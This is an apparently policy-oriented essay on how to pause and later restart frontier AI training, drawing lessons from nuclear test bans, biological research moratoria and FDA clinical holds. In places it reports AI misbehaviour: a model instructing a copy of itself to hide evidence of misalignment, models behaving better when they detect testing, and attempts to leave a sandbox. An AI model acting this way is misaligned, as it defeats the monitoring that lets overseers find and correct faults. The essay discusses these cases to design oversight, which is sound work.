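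A trained team today includes the models it works with and the tools that connect them. If those models make a team twice as productive, switching them off for a pause would reduce its output as much as sending half the team home. It would also slow safety work, including the repairs the pause was meant to allow time for. According to Mathur, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei described that number as typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Claude is also helping the company write replacements for outside software.

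The case for switching the models off is that they may be unreliable at the work a restart depends on. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. If that model reviewed the logs of its own copies, a clean result would be weak evidence that they had behaved well. But human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that some had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

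People can check a model's reviews by sampling. If 5% of the environments a model has approved are faulty, someone who re-examines 59 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. That is a manageable amount of work, provided the team still includes people who can recognise a faulty environment without asking the model.

During a pause, the developer should therefore keep an older, well-studied model available for monitoring, repairs and test writing, and have people check samples of its work. The model whose behaviour caused the pause should run only in sealed tests, as the subject of the investigation. Stronger models could join the safety work once they had passed tests of their own. Staff should also restart and test a small model without AI help from time to time, since a serious incident could make every recent model unavailable at once.

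## Nuclear testing: readiness to resume as a written requirement

American nuclear weapons laboratories have long had to keep staff skilled in kinds of testing that the government has forbidden. The United States halted all nuclear tests in 1958, gave up all but underground tests in 1963, and halted those too in 1992. Because the first halt had ended badly, military leaders insisted in 1963 on a written list of what the country had to preserve.

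### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The moratorium was informal, with no inspectors and no limit on preparing for new tests. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961, when it began a series of almost fifty explosions.

Soviet scientists had been getting ready for much of that time. The State Department collection *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* includes the record of a meeting that November at which the intelligence analyst Herbert Scoville described the preparations. He thought design work had gone on vigorously since 1958, logistical work had begun in the spring of 1961, and the heavy build-up in the north had probably started only in July. Anyone watching for the build-up would have had at most two months' warning.

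American preparations had stalled. In April 1961 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs warheads, asked to lay cables and install instruments at the Nevada test site. The government refused in May because the subject was too sensitive. The United States still carried out an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, though Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* describes it as a small explosion.

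Atmospheric tests, which gave better data, took much longer to restart. President Kennedy ordered preparations on 2 November, and the first test in the Pacific took place nearly six months later, on 25 April 1962. Planners had no confirmed site, because one Pacific atoll was politically awkward and they did not know whether they could use Christmas Island. Meanwhile, underground testing went more slowly than expected. After one explosion, crews dug for almost two months to get an adequate sample.

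The laboratories had also run short of data. They normally designed, tested and redesigned in a cycle of about a year, but during the moratorium they had only test results from 1958 and earlier. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy that the newest weapons already differed from tested designs by as much as was prudent. Time's *The Atom* reported that about 30 weapons developed since 1958 were still waiting for full tests.

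Seaborg worried most that the Soviet Union could prepare another test series while a treaty was in force. One official suggested that the United States do the same. Seaborg didn't think that was feasible, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed that it would be difficult for the country to prepare for something it had promised not to do. According to The Harvard Crimson's paraphrase of a March 1962 speech, Kennedy argued that scientists can't be expected to keep preparing tests that may never take place. The following January, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) promised to stay ready to test at any time and never again to accept an indefinite moratorium.

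Being unprepared clearly delayed US testing by some months, but it is less clear whether this did serious harm. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought equality with the Soviet Union in every technology mattered less than whether the United States had what it needed for its security. Bundy wrote "not impressive" beside part of Seaborg's case for new tests. Seaborg's commission ran the tests, so it had an interest in finding that the halt had been harmful.

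### The four safeguards of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, feared that the country would relax. They made their support depend on four safeguards, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) sets out:

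- a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories, with research that would attract scientists and keep them
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances on 10 September 1963, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

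The Pentagon had already set deadlines for the third safeguard. In August the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, sent the Senate a letter that set the time allowed between the decision to test and the first test, for each kind of atmospheric test. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) reprints the letter.

| Kind of test | What it is for | Target |
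|---|---|---|
| Proof | Checking a weapon already in the stockpile | 2 months |
| Operational system | Checking a weapon together with its missile or aircraft | 2 to 3 months |
| Development | Trying a new design | 3 months |
| Effects | Measuring what an explosion does to bases, missiles or radar | 6 months |

The letter also required one plan for the whole government, with regular updates and checks of readiness. These were objectives, and the defence secretary expected to need about a year to meet the six-month target.

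Seaborg told the committee that his agency would spend about $121 million over 20 months to reach this state: $18 million on aircraft fitted with instruments, $22 million on construction at Johnston Island and in Hawaii, and the rest on equipment, rockets and practice flights. He expected maintaining it to cost $20 million to $25 million a year after that, about a fifth of the initial cost.

The second safeguard was harder to budget for. The commission asked for $17.9 million for 12 new buildings and extensions, including a radiochemistry building, an occupational health laboratory and a $255,000 cafeteria extension. Los Alamos, the other laboratory that designs warheads, had wanted the health laboratory for years, and the request had failed before. Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the committee, asked why it had suddenly become urgent. General Austin Betts, who ran the commission's weapons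 division, replied that the government had decided to improve the laboratories "to show the people in the laboratory that weapons work is still important".

That was a reasonable purpose, since a scientist who thinks a field is closing will look for another job. It also shows how easily managers can count spending they already wanted as part of a duty to "maintain modern laboratories". Hosmer said he knew of nobody with overall responsibility for the safeguards. He thought the four together would need about $1 billion of investment and another $250 million a year, far more than the commission was requesting.

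### How the duty loosened

The promise to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" lasted a little over 12 years. Underground tests turned out to be very useful, atmospheric tests would have been unpopular, and the standby force was expensive. In January 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement to keeping a "basic capability". In 1993 Congress forbade any spending on readiness for atmospheric tests, a capability the United States had never used.

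By then underground testing had stopped as well. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992, and nine days later President George H. W. Bush signed a spending law in which Congress had included a nine-month moratorium. His successors have continued it.

In August 1995 President Clinton announced new safeguards for a treaty that would ban every nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* presents them as the conditions on which the United States would join. They replaced underground testing with scientific work on existing weapons and kept the earlier duty to maintain strong laboratories almost word for word. They also required the country to keep a basic capability to resume the banned tests, but set no deadline. Two more safeguards covered detection and intelligence.

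The sixth safeguard was new and set out when testing could resume. Each year, the secretaries of defence and energy, advised by the directors of the weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces, would certify that the weapons were safe and reliable. If they could not do so for a type of weapon essential to deterrence, the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. This procedure was much clearer than the readiness duty because it specified who had to judge, what they had to judge and how often. In 1999, senators drafted a version that required written reasons, including any minority views. They meant to make the safeguards binding on later presidents, but the Senate rejected the treaty that year by 51 votes to 48.

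### Test readiness since 1992

Officials measure test readiness by how many months the United States would need to carry out a nuclear test after an order. Clinton set a target of two to three years in 1993, and George W. Bush's administration tried to cut it to 18 months. By 2017 planners assumed 6 to 10 months for a simple test, two to three years for one with full instruments, and about five years for a test to develop a new kind of weapon.

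These times are far longer than the three-month target for a new design in 1963. The 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, but underground tests continued, so the country still had working crews, instruments in use and designers who regularly saw whether their predictions were right. This made a quick restart possible at moderate cost. After 1992, with all tests banned, the country had none of these, so even a two-year target was difficult to meet.

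A simple test can be ready much sooner because it collects less data. It can show that a weapon explodes and serve as a signal to a rival, but it does not provide the measurements designers need to understand a fault.

The U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan* still requires the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, to make yearly updates to a plan that covers staff and test readiness. Having such a plan does not prove that the agency could carry out a test. Barry Hannah, a Navy official who oversaw work on the most numerous American warhead, told the Congressional Research Service that much of what testers had learned was being lost. He suggested a yearly rehearsal in which crews would prepare a shaft, lower a dummy device and instruments into it, and seal it as if for a real test. The exercise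 would keep people in practice and show which equipment was missing.

Official reviewers have struggled to determine whether the government is meeting its duties. A congressional commission concluded in 2009 that funding for the safeguards had been inadequate in recent years, whereas supporters of the test ban pointed to large budgets. The Congressional Research Service traced much of this disagreement to the safeguards' lack of detail, which left no agreed way to measure progress. It also warned that a fixed budget would be a poor measure, because spending $100 million on a programme doesn't show that the programme works. Readiness is easier to measure than most of the duties because reviewers can check whether a rehearsal met its deadline.

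More recently, Scheber (2025), writing in a national security journal, called for immediate action to restore the ability to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years. He also proposed that Congress set money aside in an account that officials could use only to begin preparing a test. The account would remove one source of delay but could not supply an experienced crew.

### Replacing tests with simulation and experiment

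The government has put far more effort into making tests unnecessary. Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993 to preserve the skills needed to design, build and certify nuclear weapons. Staff take warheads apart to look for ageing. Scientists model the effects of any changes on supercomputers and check the models against records of the thousand or so tests the United States carried out. They also run experiments on parts of a detonation. One machine takes X-ray images of imploding warhead parts made from a substitute for plutonium, and a giant laser reproduces some of the extreme conditions of an explosion on a tiny scale.

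If a component is ageing, engineers replace it and keep the warhead as close as possible to the design that passed its tests. When they refurbished the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, they kept the basic nuclear design but changed many other parts. Where they didn't fully understand how workers had originally made a material, they copied the old process as exactly as they could.

Congress spent $68.9 billion on this work from 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. Prices had risen roughly sixfold since 1963, so the atmospheric standby force would have cost $120 million to $150 million a year in the prices of that period. Removing the need for tests therefore cost about 35 to 44 times as much as standing ready to resume them, although the $5.3 billion also covered maintaining and rebuilding the warheads.

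The spending seems to have worked. By 2009 the secretaries of energy and defence had given the president 13 annual assessments that the weapons were sound without underground tests. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that the laboratory leaders and the commander of the nuclear forces had again certified the weapons, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

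Sceptics question how long confidence in the stockpile can last without a full test. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, argued in 2009 that only real tests or a new generation of warheads could ensure its safety. The programme relies on the same laboratories to gather the evidence and to judge it. But their directors have little reason to hide a serious fault, since finding one would bring them money and perhaps permission to test.

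### Skills that records don't hold

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, examined how much weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. The American designers they interviewed described a craft that newcomers learned by working beside experienced colleagues. Computer models left out a good deal, and designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation passed without design and testing, countries might have to reinvent nuclear weapons instead of following old plans.

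The W76 refurbishment is a smaller example. It needed a classified material called Fogbank, which the United States had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The NNSA had to build a new plant, and problems with Fogbank delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added about $69 million to its cost.

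Even complete records might not have been enough. When the new plant first made the material, it came out wrong, although workers seemed to be following the old process. Investigators eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been present in the original ingredients but was removed by modern cleaning. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down. Making an occasional small batch after the 1980s would probably have revealed the problem while some of those workers were still there to help.

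Detection skills can decay too. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2004 finding that the number of scientists working on earthquake-measuring instruments, which also detect underground explosions, had fallen almost to zero. One of the main instruments in a global network had been out of production for ten years.

None of this proves that a nuclear test would fail. The NNSA eventually made Fogbank, and its scientists still run experiments. But an engineer who was 30 at the last test, in 1992, is now 64, and nobody has checked the full set of skills since then.

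### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons and already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests.

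Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026) reported that Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said in February 2026 that an equal basis did not mean returning to huge explosions in the atmosphere. In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia and China had carried out secret explosive tests, which left the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the claim, and some experts have challenged it.

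In May, by contrast, Wright said he saw no technical need for an explosive test, though the president might want one for other reasons. TASS also reports that Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, opposes resuming explosive tests.

The safeguards of 1995 tied a restart to a technical finding about American weapons. Under the 2025 order, the reason to restart would be what rivals are doing. The laboratories can't establish that by certifying the stockpile, because it depends on intelligence about very small nuclear explosions. On 30 September 2026 the agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect such tests, according to NNSA (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated a way of muffling a test that the United States accuses China of using.

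A restart could also help rivals more than it helps the United States. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 tests, so it has about half the data. A country that has carried out only a few dozen would learn much more from another test.

### Whether readiness weakens a ban

Many supporters of a test ban see it as a step towards nuclear disarmament. They think a government that pays for crews, shafts and new laboratory buildings shows other countries that it expects to test again, and that a president who can test within months has less reason to hesitate. Rivals also can't tell whether preparations are a precaution or the start of a breach. Seaborg had this difficulty with Soviet preparations in 1961, and Moscow could have it with American ones. The Russian foreign ministry's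 arms control director told TASS that indirect signs suggested Washington might be preparing full-scale tests.

Defenders of readiness reply that there would have been no test ban without it. The Joint Chiefs made the safeguards a condition of their support in 1963, and Kennedy's assurances helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican leader, and with him the Senate. The United States then kept some ability to test in the atmosphere for 30 years without using it, which is good evidence that readiness need not lead to a restart.

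But the Joint Chiefs also got a larger programme of underground tests, so they gave up relatively little under the treaty. The 1999 vote is better evidence about the argument, because that treaty would have banned all nuclear explosions. The Joint Chiefs again supported the treaty with safeguards, and the Senate accepted these unanimously but then rejected the treaty. Most opponents doubted that the country could trust its weapons without tests or catch others cheating, and a promise to stay ready to test would not have resolved either doubt.

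A narrower form of readiness would partly answer the objection. The Congressional Research Service describes a rule under which a president who wanted to leave the treaty would have to ask Congress to vote on withdrawal together with specific tests, to be held within the official readiness time. The country could keep its crews and equipment, but a president could not use them just to send a signal without first persuading Congress that a particular test was necessary.

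## Paused biological research and clinical trials, and how a training programme differs

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times since 1974. Those pauses ended when somebody gave permission, and none of the conditions for resuming required laboratories to keep staff, equipment or samples ready. Similarly, a company needs the regulator's consent to restart a suspended clinical trial, but has to work out for itself how to remain able to run the trial.

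### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain that escaped might spread. In July 1974 a committee of 11 scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into a form that bacteria could copy. Other work could continue, though the committee urged caution with animal DNA in general.

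The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee admitted that it was responding to a possible danger, not a demonstrated one, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments for good. It could not enforce the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider a programme of experiments on the hazards, so its plan included a way to gather the evidence for ending the pause.

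In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest was ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier experiments, researchers would also have to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

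The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. If bacteria escape from a laboratory once in 100 years, and one escape in a million produces a surviving strain, the chance of a surviving strain is one in 100 million per year. This calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently, and the same is true in a safety case for AI training. The Asilomar scientists told researchers to test weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

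The "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" called for rules that would be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Formal rules took another 16 months. According to NIH (1976), its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them in June 1976 after an advisory committee debated three versions. The rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and still barred some experiments. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that they assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The Congressional Research Service (1982)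 notes that the original version applied only to research that NIH supported.

Some experiments needed more than permission to restart. At the time of Asilomar, scientists were still developing some of the weakened bacteria that the riskier experiments required. These bacteria were a new safeguard, however, and scientists had little existing capacity to preserve because most molecular biology had continued during the pause.

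### The bird flu moratorium of 2012

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

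On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they stopped work that would make these viruses spread more easily between mammals, as well as experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Other flu research continued.

In February a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended extending the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work. By October some had done so, but their conditions differed. Dutch advisers still considered the existing laboratory in Rotterdam adequate, while Canada required its highest level of containment. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that researchers should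 resume work wherever their own government had approved it, because waiting for every country was unreasonable.

The moratorium ended on those terms on 23 January 2013 with a letter from 40 scientists, as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported. The researchers who had started the pause also declared it over, but each still needed approval in their own country. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reported that work could restart at once in the European Union, Canada and China, but not in the United States. Only Fouchier could announce that he would soon resume this kind of experiment.

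Fouchier and colleagues also argued that nobody could fully assess the danger of these viruses without more experiments. An AI developer could say the same about a model it has not yet trained. The claim is partly true, but it would justify almost any experiment. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it. Reviewers have to decide based on what experts can reasonably expect to happen. The 2024 US policy defined a reasonably expected outcome as one with more than a trivial likelihood, even if experts were far from certain of it.

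### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

American officials began a wider pause on 17 October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories. They stopped government funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading through the air. People often call this gain-of-function research, although the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause did not cover privately funded research.

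The pause was to last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. This condition concerned the government's procedure, so no laboratory could meet it by improving its safeguards. The evidence came from two symposia, an expert advisory board and a risk-benefit assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two of the firm's staff, later called for more basic research on laboratory safety, which suggests that the data behind the assessment were limited.

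In January 2017 the White House science office published guidance that let each department resume funding once it had its own review process. The health department finished setting up its process in December and ended the pause for its own research. According to Epstein, the pause stayed in force for every department that had not set up one.

Under the new framework, officials above the funding agency judged each project by eight criteria. These included whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory had shown it could work safely and respond to accidents. The laboratory criterion came closest of any of these rules to addressing readiness, but it tested capacity at the restart and did nothing to preserve it beforehand.

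The White House guidance required projects to satisfy all the criteria, but the health department weakened this by writing only that reviewers would "consider" them. Epstein points out that this wording let reviewers trade one criterion against another, though nobody knows whether it affected any decision.

The guidance also exempted vaccine production and disease surveillance, even if the work created a pathogen that would otherwise have needed review. The 2024 policy removed this exemption because a worthwhile purpose doesn't make a dangerous organism safe. The exemption for safety research in Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness. An exemption based on what the work could produce, rather than on its purpose, would be safer.

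Two projects frozen in 2014 passed the new review in 2018 after changes that reduced their risks. Reviewers considered only two more proposals by 2024, allowing one to go ahead without its riskiest parts and rejecting the other. Yet 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered a survey thought their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of the research. Some scientists may also have moved to other subjects during three years without funding, but reviewers had no reason under the criteria to check whether they had.

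### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but never did. On 5 May, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which was meant to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and suspended funding for projects that might fall into that category. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed the deadline, and in September Reason (2025) found signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

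The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), permanently bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research but exempts most purely computational research. A project that only might be dangerous can receive funding after an independent third-party body reviews it and recommends that it proceed, though the funding agency makes the final decision. The body should finish its review within 90 days where practicable, and emergencies or critical national security needs can justify a faster one.

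Under a new policy on high-risk life science research, if a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the lead scientist has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy as a move from regulating a limited list of pathogens to regulating research by its possible consequences. AI regulators face a similar choice between limiting the computing power used in training and limiting what a model can do.

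Possible cases stay suspended until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. When the policy came out, NIH promised guidance within 120 days and confirmed that the affected projects were still on hold, in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). By then, a project that would easily pass the review could have been waiting almost 15 months because there was nobody to review it.

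| Pause | Expected length | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference early in 1975 | 7 months to the conference, almost 23 to the NIH guidelines |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | 369 days, and longer in the United States |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 38 months for the health department |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | 120 days to a new policy | 441 days to the policy, and longer for suspended projects |

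Much of the delay in the American funding pauses came from having to write rules and set up review after the work had stopped. For clinical trials, the government already has rules and reviewers before a pause begins.

### The clinical hold

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States (the trial's sponsor) applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the agency delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. The FDA can do this if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the sponsor hasn't provided enough information to assess the risk, so it can stop a trial that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

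A complete hold stops all the clinical work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as testing at a higher dose. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* states that a hold can cover all or only some of the trials under one application.

When the FDA puts a trial on hold, the sponsor can't recruit new patients and give them the drug. Patients already enrolled should stop taking it unless the FDA specifically allows them to continue for their own safety, since stopping a treatment suddenly can be more dangerous than continuing it.

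To end the hold, the sponsor sends a complete response, which must address every problem in the FDA's order. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to reply in writing, either lifting the hold or keeping it in place. Even if the reply is late, the sponsor must wait for notice that the trial may proceed. Under a new application, by contrast, the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. A law on training runs would need the same distinction, allowing an ordinary run to start if the regulator does not respond in time but requiring explicit permission to restart a paused one.

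The 30 days cover only the agency's reply. If the sponsor needs a new animal study, preparing the response could take a year. The rule does not require the sponsor to keep its staff, hospitals or supply of the drug, and a small company may run out of money before the trial can resume. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the application to inactive status.

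AI regulators could fairly easily copy the FDA's system of clinical hold orders and complete responses. The developer would know which problems it had to solve, and the regulator would have a deadline to reply, but missing it would not count as approval. However, the FDA can reply within 30 days because it has permanent staff who review trials all year. An AI agency that assembled its reviewers after each incident would probably miss the same deadline.

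### Five kinds of pause

Most of these activities lose something during a pause, and for most of them, some of the evidence needed to restart can be gathered in other ways. The last two rows describe AI pauses that the developers themselves called.

| Paused activity | What decays | What continues | Evidence without the paused activity | Who decides | What rivals can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
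| Nuclear test | Test crews, instruments, designers' judgement | Existing weapons, simulation, experiments on parts | Mostly available | The president, with technical advice | Test, or prepare to |
| Biological research | Funding, specialist staff | Research on other organisms and less risky questions | Good for containment, weaker for a new organism | Scientists at first, then governments and funders | Work in other countries or with private money |
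| Clinical trial | The sponsor's money, trial staff, unbroken data | Laboratory and animal studies, other trials, treatment of some enrolled patients | Often available | FDA | Test competing drugs |
| AI evaluation | Unleaked tests, baselines, testers' access | Sealed tests, reviews of old records | Partly available | The developer | Test and release their own models |
| AI training programme | Teams, leases, software, evaluation capacity | Existing models, safety research, often smaller runs | Partly available | The developer | Train a stronger model within months |

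### Permission and readiness

Restarting a training programme requires both permission and readiness. So does restarting nuclear testing, which is why the Joint Chiefs asked for written safeguards in 1963. Biology provides a clearer contrast. After a year without H5N1 transmission experiments, Fouchier could plan to resume as soon as he had permission, because flu viruses keep for years in a freezer and his laboratory could go on studying flu in other ways.

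A developer can store a checkpoint as reliably as a laboratory can store a frozen virus, but it can't preserve its computing cluster and team in the same way, and what counts as ready changes during the pause. A virologist who runs a planned experiment a year late may get an equally useful result, whereas a developer that finishes a training run a year late would probably have a model that its rivals had already surpassed.

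Clinical trials are a partial counterexample, because a competitor's better drug can make a suspended trial pointless. But drug development is slow, so a two-month hold rarely changes the outcome, whereas an AI developer could lose most of its lead in that time. Readiness to restart should therefore be a written requirement in AI, even though biology has mostly managed without one. The requirement can be narrower if a government doesn't mind the developer losing its lead. It would then cover only what is needed to judge a restart, such as testers and baseline results, and the developer would decide how many chips to keep.

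### Keeping the existing model in use

A pause in training takes nothing away from customers at first, because they can keep using the current model. Pauses in other fields can work the same way. The United States kept its nuclear weapons in service after it stopped testing them, and a drug can stay on the market while the FDA has a trial of a new use on hold.

A training programme differs because an AI model in use can help build the next one. Unlike a stored warhead, it can do design work, such as writing training code, repairing environments and generating data. Continued use can therefore prepare for the restart and also weaken the pause. Amodei's proposed wait and OpenAI's September halt to internal use both limit this help.

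The existing model may also share the fault that caused the pause. Clinical holds handle this better than the AI pauses have, because they cover enrolled patients as well as new ones. Enrolled patients stop the treatment by default, but the FDA can allow exceptions. An order to pause training should also specify who may continue using the current model, with what tools, and for which tasks. Customers who only exchange text with a model may be able to continue safely even if agents with access to company systems have to stop.

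### Predicting the next model from smaller ones

Smaller training runs, like those OpenAI continued in August, can fail to reveal a skill that appears only in a larger model. Medicine and biology also rely on imperfect predictions. A drug can cause side effects in people that did not appear in animal studies, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between humans.

Drug trials reduce risk by starting with small doses and raising them in steps, and a staged training run works in a similar way. But a drug is the same substance at every dose, whereas training changes the model itself.

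Research on altered viruses is a better comparison, because the organism can change in ways the researchers did not intend. NIH once addressed this with a condition in a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan. The researchers had to stop and report to NIH if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain. Epstein describes the condition as part of a later dispute over whether the work should have had a stricter review, but it was still a clearer stopping rule than most in AI. A training run could have a similar measurable limit on, for example, how often the model tries to leave its sandbox.

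Measurement would be the weak point, because a model, unlike a virus, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Clinical trials have a milder version of this problem. Patients' expectations can affect the results, so doctors hide who is receiving the drug. Hiding a test from a capable model is harder. This difficulty, more than any difference in scale, makes evidence from smaller models less secure than evidence from small doses in medicine.

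### Other uses for the hardware

A developer that pauses training can use its chips to run models for paying customers. Similarly, a secure flu laboratory can study a different virus, and a hospital can join another trial. Among these cases, only nuclear test shafts have no other use.

A virologist who switches to ordinary flu during a pause still handles viruses every day and stays in practice. At a paused AI developer, serving customers keeps the chips running and brings in money, but it gives the pretraining team little chance to practise pretraining. A long pause should therefore allow small training runs unless there is a strong reason to ban them.

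Renting out chips during a pause can also make them harder to recover. A laboratory can finish one experiment and start another, but a company that has rented out a cluster for a year can't take it back if the safety evidence arrives after four months. If a developer wants to be able to restart, its contracts should let it reclaim part of the hardware at short notice, even though tenants will pay less on those terms.

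### What rivals do with the time

Biological pauses have also left rivals free to continue. In January 2013 Fouchier could prepare to resume while American researchers waited for rules that NIH published on 21 February. The harm to those who waited was limited because flu researchers publish their results, and the American rules required researchers to expect to share their findings widely. A laboratory that waits may lose credit for a discovery but can still read about it. AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a developer that pauses falls behind in knowledge as well as in products.

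A hold can work even in a secretive, competitive industry. Drug companies guard their research and race one another to market, yet they stop trials when the FDA orders them to. They can't lawfully sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval, and their competitors face the same rules. Congress could create a similar incentive by barring all developers, American or foreign, from selling a frontier model in the United States unless it had passed a common set of tests. An American company that paused would then be protected from losing its home market to a less careful rival. The ban wouldn't affect a model that a foreign government trained only for its own use.
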